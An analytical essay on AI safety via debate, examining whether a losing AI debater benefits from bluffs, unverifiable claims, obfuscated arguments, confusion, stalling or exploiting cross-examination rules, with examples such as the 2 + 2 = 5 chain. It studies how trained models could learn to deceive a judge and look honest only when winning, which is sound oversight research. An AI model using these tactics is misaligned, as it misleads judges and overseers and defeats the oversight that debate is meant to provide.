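# What a losing debater stands to gain in AI safety via debate

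## How the debate game works and why someone is losing

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge decides who argued better, and that decision sets the reward both systems learn from. The game is zero-sum, so any gain for one debater is an equal loss for the other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that telling the truth would be the best way to win.

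In a zero-sum debate, the loser may well know it is losing before the end. A debater is losing if it expects the judge to decide against it should the debate continue as it stands. It can concede, make unverifiable claims (ones that neither the judge nor the opponent can check within the debate), overwhelm the judge with arguments, or confuse the judge into picking the wrong side. Whether any of these options benefits the debater depends a good deal on why it is losing and on how the judge's opinion is converted into a reward.

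### The game of 2018

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, and may be instructed, for example, to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. Each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob takes the lead by answering Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's certainty is not a reason to stop, because a judge who was sure of Bali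 after the second statement had not yet thought of the passport.

Now suppose that Alice had dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii instead of making the remark about the passport. Under the 2018 rules she should lose, however good a choice Hawaii is, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska and a debater who switches arguments has admitted defeat. The rule is meant to make a single debate informative about everything that bears on the question. All of that forms a tree of points and counterpoints far too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows one path down it. If both debaters are strong and each sticks to its line, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about who plays better. Irving and colleagues grant that the rule is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they had in mind the end of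 training, when both debaters already use the best arguments available. Before that point, a debater that has opened badly gains nothing by saying that it has since found a better argument.

The argument that debate favors honesty rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An example from the same paper shows how this could be true. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and Bob again picks the false part. They repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. A range of a million takes about twenty halvings. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply. Irving and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind.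 A judge limited to fast computation (polynomial time) who checks a single proposed answer can settle the problems in the class NP. With optimal debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit, which computer scientists believe is far larger.

The arithmetic works because Bob can always find the false half and the judge never makes a mistake. When both conditions hold, a liar has lost from her first statement, whatever she tries afterwards. But an obfuscated argument is so large that Bob could not find the flaw even if he knew the conclusion was wrong, and real judges make mistakes. Desperate tactics are therefore worth discussing only where at least one condition fails, and Irving and colleagues say that whether lying is harder than refutation in a given setting is an empirical matter.

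Their larger hope was that in every equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters would try to tell the truth in the most convincing way they could. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither debater can gain by changing only its own. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) later formalized the game and used the standard fact that in a two-player zero-sum game, a player's expected reward is the same in every equilibrium. This reward is called the value of the game. So once both answers are on the table, a debater that can foresee the best arguments on each side already knows what reward to expect from the rest of the debate.

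### Debate as a way to train models

*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (Wells and colleagues, 2026), which describes training models on debates about competition mathematics, stresses that debate is primarily a training procedure. After training, the model can simply answer a user's question without a debate. By the standard in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a debate protocol succeeds if every equilibrium of its game leads the answering model to the correct answer on almost all questions.

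Reinforcement learning, the training method used here, makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it more reward than usual, so a bluff that wins one debate also makes later bluffs more likely. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each question and compared every debater's reward with the average of the eight for the same role. Suppose a debater in a hopeless position concedes in seven of them, for a reward of 0, and bluffs and wins in the eighth, for a reward of 1. The average is 0.125. The training step then makes the bluff more likely, with a weight of 0.875, and each concession less likely, with a weight of 0.125. A tactic that usually fails can therefore spread, as long as it does better than whatever the same debater would have done otherwise. If an honest argument won more often from the same position, training would favor it over bluffing.

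This can happen without the model calculating its odds. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy model in which a trait that merely accompanied high reward became more common, even though the reward function did not refer to it, and a trait that accompanied low reward became rarer. A trait that never appeared could not become more or less common. So a debater has to use a desperate tactic at least once, by accident or by imitating human debaters, before training can favour it.

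The judge usually doesn't learn while the debaters train. Wells and colleagues used an AI judge that was frozen, meaning it stayed the same throughout training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study of training with an AI judge's feedback. Irving and colleagues also kept their judge fixed in a small experiment with images. They argued that training it together with the debaters would require already knowing the truth, which debate is supposed to do without. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, did train judge and debaters in parallel in one experiment, on questions whose answers he already had. The choice matters to a losing debater because a trick that fools a frozen judge will keep fooling it unless the opponent learns to expose the trick.

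Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, notes that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, had worked well in Go and other games without any theoretical guarantee. Irving and colleagues describe a possible failure cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

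### How a debater comes to be losing

In many experiments, the experimenters assign each debater one of two answers to defend. One of the answers is wrong, so one debater has to defend a wrong answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, assigned sides at random in debates between people about short stories that the judge had not read. They penalized the judge slightly for every extra round. They did not penalize the debaters, because doing so would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose faster, perhaps by arguing worse.

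Assigning sides departs from the 2018 proposal, in which no one has to lie and both debaters may argue for the same thing. Irving and colleagues assigned one honest player and one liar in their image experiment only as a test, reasoning that if honesty beats every liar, a debater trained to play optimally would become honest. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on work at New York University and Anthropic, Bowman (2023) gave another reason to assign sides. When a model picks its own side, nobody can assume it has picked the one the evidence supports, so he preferred something closer to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect.

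Even when debaters choose their answers freely, one may find that its opponent has taken the best one. If Bob sees Alice's answer before giving his own, he can easily give the same one. Kovařík and Carey randomise who argues first and treat the debaters alike, so identical answers give the two sides an even split. In the debates Wells and colleagues ran, the debaters often presented essentially the same solution and then either agreed or quarrelled over superficial details. If Bob and Alice answer at the same moment, he may discover only afterwards that hers is better, and the rule against switching arguments then prevents him from changing his.

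Wells and colleagues gave the debaters different roles, partly to get real disagreement. A proposer offers an answer, and a critic is rewarded when the judge rejects it. Kenton and colleagues used the same roles. The proposer can offer any answer, but the critic has to attack correct answers as well as wrong ones to be rewarded. Against a correct answer, it has nothing true to say that ought to change the verdict. The critic is in this losing position more often as the proposer improves. At the peak of debate training, the proposer in Kenton and colleagues' study solved about 75 percent of the held-out problems, so the critic was on the wrong side in roughly three debates out of four.

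How long debaters keep ending up in losing positions depends on how the game assigns those positions. With free choice, a debater that keeps losing because it opens with bad answers can learn to open with better ones, and in an ideal equilibrium debaters rarely defend a falsehood. Under assigned sides, or with a critic who must always attack, training can't remove the bad position, so the model keeps practising what to do in it. The debater with the right answer can also expect to lose, if the judge starts out with a firm and mistaken opinion.

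### What the judge hands out

Suppose that at the end of a debate the judge assigns a probability of 0.45 to Bob's answer being right and 0.55 to Alice's. Bob's reward depends on the form of the judge's report.

Under a threshold verdict, the side the judge thinks is more likely to be right wins, so Alice gets 1 and Bob gets 0. Bob would also get 0 if the judge had given him 0.05 instead of 0.45. The 2018 image experiment used this rule, with an image classifier as the judge. The debater whose label the classifier scored higher won.

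If the judge states a credence, the experimenters can use it directly as the reward. This credence reward gives Bob 0.45 and Alice 0.55. Bowman describes the same scheme centered on zero, so that a judge who is 75 percent confident in one debater gives it a small positive reward and its opponent a small negative one. Subtracting a half from both rewards makes them add up to 0 instead of 1 but doesn't change how strategies compare, so both versions have the same equilibria. Other schemes are not linear in the credence. Radhakrishnan rewarded each debater with the difference between the raw scores that an AI judge gave to the two answers. For a credence of 0.45, this is about −0.20 for Bob and 0.20 for Alice, and it has no upper limit as the judge approaches certainty. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the logarithm of the judge's probability for its side. Those two scores add up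 to a total that varies with the credence, so that game is not strictly zero-sum.

An AI judge can also give several verdicts on the same debate. Kenton and colleagues sampled theirs eight times per debate and rewarded each side with its vote share, the fraction of verdicts in its favour. Six votes out of eight for the proposer meant 0.75 for the proposer and 0.25 for the critic. A vote share measures how much the judge's verdict varies from one run to the next, so it only sometimes behaves like a credence. If each verdict independently goes to Bob with probability 0.45, he will average 0.45 over many debates, usually with three or four votes in each. But if the judge arrives at a credence of 0.45 for Bob on every run and always votes for the likelier side, all eight votes go to Alice and Bob gets nothing, as he would under a threshold.

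Two questions are in dispute. The first is whether desperate tactics raise a losing debater's expected reward above what it would get by conceding or by arguing honestly for as long as it can. Demski (2020), in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, says that zero-sum rewards give a dishonest player reason to attack every honest argument, even for a slim chance of winning. The second question is whether the tactics, if they do raise the reward, damage what debate is meant to produce. The two answers can differ because people want different things from debate. Michael and colleagues wanted the judge to end up believing the truth, and any successful bluff defeats that purpose. Wells and colleagues cared mainly about the quality of the proposer's answers. A critic that talks the judge out of a correct solution makes the verdict wrong, but it doesn't necessarily teach the proposer to give worse answers.

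## The case that a losing debater should gamble on judge error

Demski expects debaters to keep arguing even when they have nothing honest left to say. Suppose Alice has given the right answer with a sound argument, and Bob has given a wrong answer. If Bob is honest from here on, he will certainly lose. If he says something false that the judge might believe, he might win. Bob should therefore make the false claim, because in a zero-sum game where rewards depend only on the verdict, the penalty for being caught is no worse than the loss he already expects.

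### Certain defeat and the last word

The argument in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* relies on defeaters, which are replies that show, or seem to show, the judge why the previous argument fails. Demski assumes that every dishonest argument has an honest defeater and that no honest argument has one, so Bob has no honest reply to Alice. But Demski's judge is fallible. In his example, the judge is choosing a travelling salesman's route and approves any route the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distance. This judge will correct the mistake if somebody explains it well enough. However, Demski cautiously assumes that a clever enough debater could find a convincing reply to anything, including that explanation.

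Bob then replies to Alice, and the judge sides with him. Alice exposes the reply, and the judge sides with her again. This can go on until the debate stops, and whoever spoke last wins. Demski puts Bob's chances of winning at 50 percent, compared with zero if he concedes. He concludes that honesty is not an equilibrium in this game, because a debater with no honest arguments left gains by being dishonest. Rohin Shah replied in the comments that a dishonest debater may well keep going like this and still lose.

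Scoring every reply separately, instead of judging the debate once at the end, doesn't remove the incentive as long as the scores are zero-sum. Suppose each convincing counterargument takes one point from the opponent and gives it to the speaker. Bob gains a point for a convincing lie and loses it again when Alice refutes him, so at worst he breaks even. If there is a 10 percent chance that the debate ends right after his turn, the lie is worth a tenth of a point on average, even against an opponent who refutes every lie. (Demski's own scoring rule makes a refuted argument cost more than a successful refutation earns, and so gives up the zero-sum property.)

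Demski also describes a strategy in which a debater is honest whenever it has an honest argument and lies only when it would otherwise have to concede. Against honest opponents that always refute its lies, this strategy does no worse than full honesty. If they sometimes miss a lie, it does better, and training will favour it. A model could therefore look honest in almost every debate it is winning and still have learned to bluff when it is losing.

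### A model of the gamble

Suppose the judge's final leaning is a number. Under a threshold verdict, Bob wins if it is above 0 and Alice wins if it is below. Because Bob is behind, the leaning averages −1, but it varies from one debate to the next according to a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the standard deviation measures how widely.

Bob wins about 2 percent of the time when the standard deviation is 0.5, about 16 percent when it is 1, and about 31 percent when it is 2. The judge's average leaning is the same in all three cases, so Bob wins more often only because the judge is less predictable. Alice's chances fall by the same amount, which gives her an equally strong reason to want a predictable judge.

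A bluff can help Bob even if it makes him look worse on average. Suppose the judge finds the bluff weak on the whole, so that it lowers the average to −1.5 but raises the standard deviation to 2. Bob now wins about 23 percent of the time. With honest argument, he would have won 16 percent of the time if the standard deviation were 1, and 2 percent if it were 0.5. His chances depend on the size of his deficit divided by the standard deviation, so a bluff that doubles the standard deviation helps him unless it also at least doubles the deficit.

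However large the standard deviation, though, Bob's chance of winning stays below 50 percent unless he moves the average enough that it is no longer against him.

The model makes several assumptions, some of them doubtful. It treats a narrow loss and a humiliating one as equally bad for Bob, with no extra penalty if the judge catches a lie. It assumes that Bob can set the standard deviation and that Alice does nothing to reduce it. It also assumes that a confused judge errs in both directions equally often. If the judge took confusion as a sign of dishonesty, Bob's average might fall to −3, and then even a standard deviation of 2 would leave him with about a 7 percent chance of winning, less than half of what he had by arguing honestly at a standard deviation of 1. Finally, Bob has to know that he is behind. If he is ahead by 1, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 cuts his chances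 from 84 percent to 69 percent.

Kovařík and Carey expected this behaviour in real debates, noting that a losing player might deliberately complicate the game to increase the variance of the outcome, as people do in Go.

The last assumption also separates two kinds of desperate tactics. One kind only makes the judge less predictable, which helps a debater that is behind and harms one that is ahead. The other kind biases the judge towards whoever uses it. It helps from any position, so calling it desperate is a little misleading. Developers could reduce the first kind by putting debaters in losing positions less often, but this would not reduce the second, because the winning side wants to use it too.

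### Unverifiable claims and sheer complexity

Suppose Bob, defending Bali in the vacation debate, says that his cousin got an expedited passport in four days. Neither Alice nor the judge can check this. An ideal judge would ignore the claim, because Bob could have made it whether or not it was true. Real judges sometimes believe such claims and sometimes hold them against the debater, which makes the verdict less predictable without necessarily favouring Bob on average. In that case the claim is a gamble, and Bob should make it only if he is behind.

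The rules of a debate can bias the judgment in favor of claims that nobody can check. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics puzzles, with one side defending a wrong answer. The judge was told to accept any claim that both debaters agreed on, and an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. Such a rule is reasonable, because a judge who must check everything personally gains little from a debate. But an opponent can't show a flaw in a claim that nobody can check, so the claim tends to count as true, and a debater should use one whether it is winning or losing.

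A dishonest debater can exploit the same rule more thoroughly by making an argument so complex that the honest debater can't locate the error. In the prime-counting example, Bob could always tell which half of Alice's range held the error. Barnes and colleagues considered a case where he can't. Suppose the question is whether any string of zeros and ones has a certain property. The honest debater has an argument that such a string must exist but doesn't know which string it is. The dishonest debater, who doesn't know either, claims that no such string begins with 0 and none begins with 1. One of those claims is false, and the honest debater has to guess which one to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits the challenged half again, and so on. If the strings have twenty digits and only one has the property, the honest debater has about a one in a million chance of reaching it.

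A milder case came up when Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water would squirt from two pipes. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to conclude that one pipe would squirt farther. When she argued the honest side, she was fairly sure this was wrong, because a difference would have allowed a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the mistake. A judge could still have preferred the perpetual motion argument. The researchers didn't want to depend on that, because the judge would have had to weigh two large arguments as wholes, and debate is supposed to make that unnecessary.

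How much a losing debater gains from complexity depends on how the judge treats an argument so complex that neither side can find a flaw in it. If the judge accepts such arguments, the first debater to produce one almost certainly wins. If the judge disregards everything that nobody can follow, that may include the honest case, and the verdict becomes close to random. Barnes and colleagues described the problem as one of forcing a draw, which only a debater that expects to lose would want.

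A debater can also use complexity to evade challenges. In the discussion under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski describes a debater who claims that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less than that. When asked which step of the opponent's proof is wrong, the debater answers that the proof may be enormous and there isn't time to search it, but that the calculation shows it must contain an error. The debater then asks the opponent to find the fault in this calculation, and defends each step with another calculation of the same kind. If the debate's length is limited, the judge may never see the contradiction.

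### Confusion and stalling in feature debates

These examples don't show whether gullible judges are to blame. Kovařík and Carey built a toy game called feature debate, in which the judge reasons perfectly and the debaters never lie. They found that a debater can still benefit from confusing the judge or stalling.

A world in this game is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question is the value of some function f of the features, which also lies between 0 and 1. The debaters see the whole world and answer with numbers a₁ and a₂. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time, N turns each. False reports are pointless, because the judge can check one feature and would punish a lie. The judge starts out knowing how probable each world is. After all 2N turns, the judge's belief b is the average value of f over the worlds that fit the revealed features. The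 first debater's reward is |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|, and the second debater's is the negative of that.

If Alice answers 1 and Bob answers 0, her reward is 2b − 1, where b is the judge's credence in her answer. The reward runs from −1 to 1, and there is no threshold at which one side automatically gets the maximum reward.

The true answer wins in this game if f depends on no more than N features, since the honest debater can reveal them all without help. With even one more feature, she may be unable to prove her answer. Suppose f is 1 only if K particular features are all 1, and they are. Alice has to reveal all K to prove her answer, while Bob only has to avoid revealing any, so she runs out of turns if K is greater than N. Bob needs no trick, because the question itself gives him the advantage. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair.

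Their example of confusion uses the question of whether an odd number of K features equal 1. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's belief stays at one half until the last feature is revealed. When K exceeds N, Bob can keep it there by talking about other things, which gets him 0 instead of −1. This helps him only because he would otherwise have lost, so confusion, like a gamble, makes sense only for a debater who is behind. But in this game he doesn't need a lucky verdict, because the confusion itself raises the judge's credence in his wrong answer to one half.

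A small change to the same question makes the judge swing back and forth between two answers. Suppose twenty features matter and each has a one in a thousand chance of being 1, but in the actual world all of them are 1. When a debater reveals the first 1, the judge thinks any more are very unlikely, so is about 98 percent sure that the total is odd. After the second 1, the judge is about 98 percent sure that it is even. As long as there are features left to reveal, the last speaker can choose which of these beliefs the judge ends with.

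Kovařík and Carey proved that when both debaters give optimal answers and argue optimally, the one who argues second expects a reward equal to the distance between the two answers. In the swinging debate almost any answer is optimal, so nearly the whole reward can go to the last speaker. The speaking order is random, so a debater with a false answer has an even chance of speaking last. This is the coin toss Demski described, but here it arises even though the judge makes no mistakes in reasoning. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether reversing the speaking order makes a large difference to the rewards. If it does, the debate is probably far from promoting the truth.

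Debate is biased in favour of whoever speaks last, but a losing debater usually can't be sure of doing so. When the order or the stopping time is random, prolonging the debate is a gamble on speaking last. If Bob knows he will speak last, he can save a bold claim for the end, and he should do that even when he is ahead.

Stalling works differently. In a numerical example of Kovařík and Carey's construction, f is 1 if three yes-or-no features are all yes, and 0 otherwise. The judge initially considers yes and no equally likely for each feature, and each debater has five turns. All three features are in fact yes. Alice has answered 1 and Bob has answered 0. Alice needs three turns to show that all the features are yes, which raises the judge's belief in her answer to 1 and gives Bob a payoff of −1.

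In a more complicated version of the question, f falls to 0 if a fourth feature, the problem, is exactly 1, unless three further features, the fixes, are also all exactly 1. Each of these four could be any number between 0 and 1, so the judge initially assigns zero probability to an exact 1. All four are in fact exactly 1, so the fixes cancel the problem and Alice is still right. Bob reveals the problem, and the judge's belief drops to 0. Alice needs three turns to reveal the fixes, which leaves her two turns for the first three features. She reveals two of them, the belief ends at one half, and both debaters get 0. No order of play gets her more. Bob has raised his reward from −1 to 0 with one true statement about a problem that the fixes cancel.

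Stalling has a certain effect, so it isn't a gamble, and it helps Bob even though the reward rises smoothly with the judge's credence. He would also stall if he were ahead, to protect his lead. In ordinary debates, stalling favours whichever side the judge is inclined to believe when patience runs out. A debater should therefore stall if it looks good now and expects to be found out later. If the judge already disbelieves it, stalling only makes it lose sooner.

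Human debaters stalled for time in the early OpenAI debates, which had few rules. In one exchange that Barnes and colleagues describe, the dishonest debater stalled by pretending not to understand an awkward question, and added a new question to regain control of the conversation. Dishonest debaters could often ignore requests to focus on one step, and the judge lost track of which objections they had answered.

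Confusion and stalling work only when arguments interact, so that one statement can change what another means. They fail in feature debates where the features are independent pieces of evidence about the answer. Each feature then shifts the judge's belief, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), by an amount that doesn't depend on what else the judge has heard. Each debater presents its strongest evidence, and it makes no difference who speaks last. Once the trailing debater's remaining evidence is too weak to carry the judge past the midpoint between the two answers, the debate can stop without changing the outcome.

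### Buying a coin toss under the cross-examination rule

Rules meant to expose a dishonest debater can also give it new ways to gamble. The physics debaters at OpenAI often got away with ambiguity. In a puzzle about an iceberg containing an air bubble, a dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when defending one step and the ice plus the air when defending another. Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination. A debater can question an earlier copy of its opponent, which can't tailor its answer to the rest of the debate because it hasn't seen it. If the copy's answer differs from what the opponent says now, the debater shows the judge the contradiction.

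Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers proposed teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning to suit the argument, she can issue a challenge. Bob's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed passage and answers the same question Bob did. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate with both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the debate. The idea is that if Bob has changed his meaning, his answer will look different from his partner's, which gives Alice's partner better than even odds of guessing correctly.

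The flaw, as a commenter on the write-up pointed out, is that Alice's partner can guess blindly and be right half the time, even if Bob and his partner have been perfectly consistent. So a dishonest team should issue a challenge as soon as it thinks its chance of convincing the judge has fallen below 50 percent, even if a wrong guess loses the debate, because it expected to lose anyway. A team with a 20 percent chance of persuading the judge can raise its chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent by accusing an honest opponent of inconsistency.

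The bluffs in the normal model require a gullible judge, but this gamble doesn't involve the judge. The rule creates a lottery with known odds, and a debater with worse odds in the main debate will take it.

A second commenter called this a fatal flaw, because a workable rule would have to give a spurious challenge only a tiny chance of success. They suggested dropping the guess and letting the challenger win if the two partners gave different answers to a yes-or-no question, but recognized that a challenger could then ask something so obscure that two honest partners would disagree by accident. Another reply noted that a dishonest pair could agree in advance to say yes to everything. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested the team rule, and the blind guess is used only in the version for human debaters. With AI debaters, a copy of the opponent answers, and nobody has to guess who said what.

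The same arithmetic applies to ordinary objections, as the researchers noticed. A dishonest debater with a 10 percent chance of winning has reason to raise any objection that would succeed more than 10 percent of the time. As its chance of winning falls, weaker objections become worth raising. Even rules meant to be used in good faith can have the same problem. In another version of debate for people, a debater surprised by an answer could go back to an earlier point and replay the debate from there. The researchers had to rely on good faith to stop a debater who expected to lose from going back forever.

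### What trailing contestants do elsewhere

Economists have studied the same choice in tournaments, which reward people for beating rivals rather than for their absolute performance. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2012) credit Bronars and Hvide with showing that rewards for relative performance can increase risk taking. *Strategic risk-taking in dynamic contests* (Usvitskiy, 2022) is the closest match to the normal model. It analyzes a winner-take-all contest in which players choose how much risk to take in each period. In equilibrium, the trailing player always takes the most risk available and the leader takes the least. Participants in Usvitskiy's laboratory experiment mostly tended to do the same. The size of the lead didn't seem to matter to them, and in the normal model it doesn't change whether more or less risk is better.

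Weightlifting offers unusually clear field evidence because lifters announce each weight before they attempt it, so researchers can separate the risk a lifter chose from the result. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. The same athlete announced at least 1.8 kilograms more when in sixth place than when in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Between neighbouring places, risk rose most from first to second and from third to fourth. Fourth is the first place without a medal, so the prize threshold seems to have encouraged gambling, much as a threshold verdict would in a debate.

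Below sixth place, the extra risk shrank again, and it disappeared from about seventeenth place down. Genakos and Pagliero attribute this to distant contestants having little chance of catching up whatever they do. A debate has only two contestants, but something similar could happen if even the wildest bluff had no chance of moving the judge. The normal model excludes this because its tails never reach zero. The leaders also did worse under pressure. At the same announced weight, an athlete was at least 10 percent more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when leading.

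Other results fit the simple story less well. In the model in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002), contestants take too much risk and make too little effort, even when nobody is behind. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) explains that risk makes the outcome depend more on luck and less on effort, so two equal players who both take risks can both put in less effort. It's unclear whether this applies to AI debaters, which may have no comparable reason to avoid effort. The same paper finds that overconfident players may take *less* risk than realistic ones, because each believes he is the favourite. A debater that wrongly thinks it is winning would likewise see no reason to gamble.

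The number of contestants matters too. In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024), a theoretical model with more than two competing funds, every fund starts with the maximum risk, and the leader is the one that later adjusts its strategy. Genakos and Pagliero review earlier field studies in which weak funds raised their volatility after a poor half-year and losing soccer teams made riskier substitutions. But *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments*, which uses a natural experiment with professional teams, finds no support for the prediction that those behind take more risk in the final stage because they have nothing to lose.

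On balance, these studies make the gamble plausible for a debater that knows it is behind and has a realistic chance of catching up. They are weaker evidence that the gamble would succeed, because a debater, unlike a weightlifter attempting a heavier lift, faces an opponent that can interfere by answering the bluff.

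## The case that an honest opponent defeats these tactics

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted that a losing debater might fight on as Demski described, but denied that this made honesty a losing strategy. The equilibrium depends on which strategy wins, so if Alice can answer each of Bob's bluffs and Bob eventually runs out of them, his persistence makes the debate longer without changing the verdict.

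In the comments under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Shah started from Demski's assumption that every dishonest argument has an honest counterargument that defeats it. Alice therefore has an honest reply whenever her opponent Bob says something dishonest. A liar may have no convincing reply to an honest argument, so honesty gives Alice at least as many options as lying would.

Demski answered that this helps only the debater with the right answer, since Bob has no honest reply once Alice has given it. Shah agreed that if the debaters speak in turn, in equilibrium the first is honest and the second does whatever gives it some chance of winning. He thought this was tolerable because developers can still use the model that answers first. Bob can bluff in every debate he is losing without giving Alice a reason to answer wrongly.

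### What has to be true for bluffing to fail

Shah's argument depends on three assumptions: that every dishonest argument has a defeater, that the honest debater can find it, and that the chain of replies ends before the debate does, with an honest argument that nobody can convincingly attack.

Demski argues for the first assumption by saying that it's hard to see what would make an argument bad if nobody could ever explain what was wrong with it. One commenter thought this wasn't enough, because a judge may understand a simple explanation of the flaw without seeing that it applies to the argument in question.

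The third assumption is easier to quantify. Suppose that each time Alice refutes Bob, he has a probability p of finding another reply that convinces the judge, and that he wins if he finds one every time. If he needs five replies, he wins about 3 percent of the time when p is 0.5 and about 59 percent when p is 0.9. If he needs twenty, he wins only about 12 percent of the time even when p is 0.9. If p is 1, the last speaker wins however long the debate is, as Demski feared. If p is less than 1, a longer debate helps Alice, although Bob still does better by bluffing than by conceding.

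This assumes the judge has the patience for a long debate. Another commenter imagined one in which A speaks for 10 minutes, B needs 20 to explain why A is wrong, A needs 40 to answer, and B needs 80. Each speech sounds convincing and explains away the one before. The debate might end eventually, but the judge would have run out of patience by then.

Shah also gave a proof for a more orderly kind of debate. Suppose the right answer follows from a few simpler answers, each of those from simpler ones still, and so on down to claims the judge can check. Alice, who is honest, gives the right answer and the simpler answers it rests on. Bob must dispute one of them or concede. If he disputes one, she defends it in the same way, until they reach a claim that the judge can check and find to be true. An honest first speaker therefore always wins a debate of unlimited length. If both debaters answer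 at once, an honest debater has at least an even chance of winning, which is the most anyone can guarantee in a symmetric zero-sum game. If the debate is limited to N levels, the argument for the right answer must also fit into N levels, and Shah doubted that it does for every question.

Demski saw a way around the proof. Instead of disputing one of Alice's claims, Bob could make her descend into an argument of his own, such as the endless case for 2 + 2 = 5. Demski accepted the proof only if the debate has to follow Alice's claims. Shah preferred rules that make each side attack the other's argument, and said that if Bob's argument still got too much attention, the debate could explore both in parallel with twice the work. A commenter who had worked on OpenAI's debate rules added that an answer whose argument can be followed to the end in time will beat one whose argument can't. If so, endless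 arguments are a danger only when the right answer also lacks a short enough argument.

### Where Shah and Demski came to agree

By the end of the exchange, Demski agreed that if honest arguments eventually have no convincing defeater, honesty is an equilibrium and dishonesty isn't. Shah agreed that if every argument has a convincing defeater, whether it is honest or not, honesty can't be the only equilibrium.

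Shah added that in this worst case no scoring rule based on the judge could single out honesty. The debaters learn from the game only which statements convince the judge and which replies overturn them. If every statement has a reply that overturns it, nothing distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones, and for any honest strategy, a sometimes dishonest one does just as well. He suspected that play would settle into either the first debater saying anything at all and the second conceding, or both replying indefinitely, with whoever speaks last winning. The result also applies to Demski's proposal to change the payoffs, and Demski conceded that he had given little reason to prefer it.

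Demski's remaining case for debate was about training. He still assumed that a convincing reply to anything exists, but thought convincing lies might be much harder to find than honest replies. Because clumsy lies lose, an already honest model would do better by lying only if it learned to lie well in a single training step. Shah agreed that such a difference in difficulty could lead to honest models in practice.

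Demski found it hard to be confident in an assumption about what training will happen to discover, and said that spelling it out had made him trust debate somewhat less. Another reason for doubt is that language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of skilled deception, so they don't have to invent lying. As a model gets better at searching for arguments, it also gets closer to the worst case, in which neither of them expected honesty to have an advantage.

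### Claims that nobody can check

Alice can't show that an unverifiable claim is false. Demski raised the extreme case of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose the answer is fish, but no evidence survives. Shah said that the honest answer is then that nobody can tell from the available information, or perhaps a guess based on what ancient Greeks usually ate. If Bob insists on fish, Alice can challenge him to support the claim, and the judge can treat his failure to do so as evidence against him.

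This reply works only if the judge penalizes debaters for leaving claims unsupported. In a separate discussion with Demski, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, suggested a norm for this. When no time is left, the judge makes a best guess. When time is left and neither debater has challenged anything, the judge assumes that each could have defended its statements for the rest of the debate. When the debaters disagree about a claim, they spend the remaining time on it. A debater who justifies a claim beats one who neither justifies its own position nor challenges the justification. The opponent can challenge a false justification, and Christiano expected opponents to learn to do so during training.

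If two conflicting claims would both survive until the debate ends, the judge ignores them. Suppose Alice answers Bob's story about his cousin's passport by saying that her neighbour waited two months for one. Neither can offer further evidence, so the judge goes back to whatever else they have established. Under Christiano's norm, Bob's story gains him nothing unless the judge forgets to apply it.

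Demski worried that a debater whom the judge trusts could refuse to explain its answers. He imagined two AI systems adding up a long list of numbers for a judge who can add only two at a time. The first says the total is 92 and gives no breakdown. The second says the total is 91, with the two halves of the list adding up to 50 and 41. When the second asks for the first's totals for each half, the first declines, because details would only give its opponent something to attack. It can also win without them. The debater who answers first can take the right answer and usually does, so a judge who votes for the likelier answer will believe 92. If debate makes the first debater honest, the judge will come to trust it, and it will then have no reason to support its claims.

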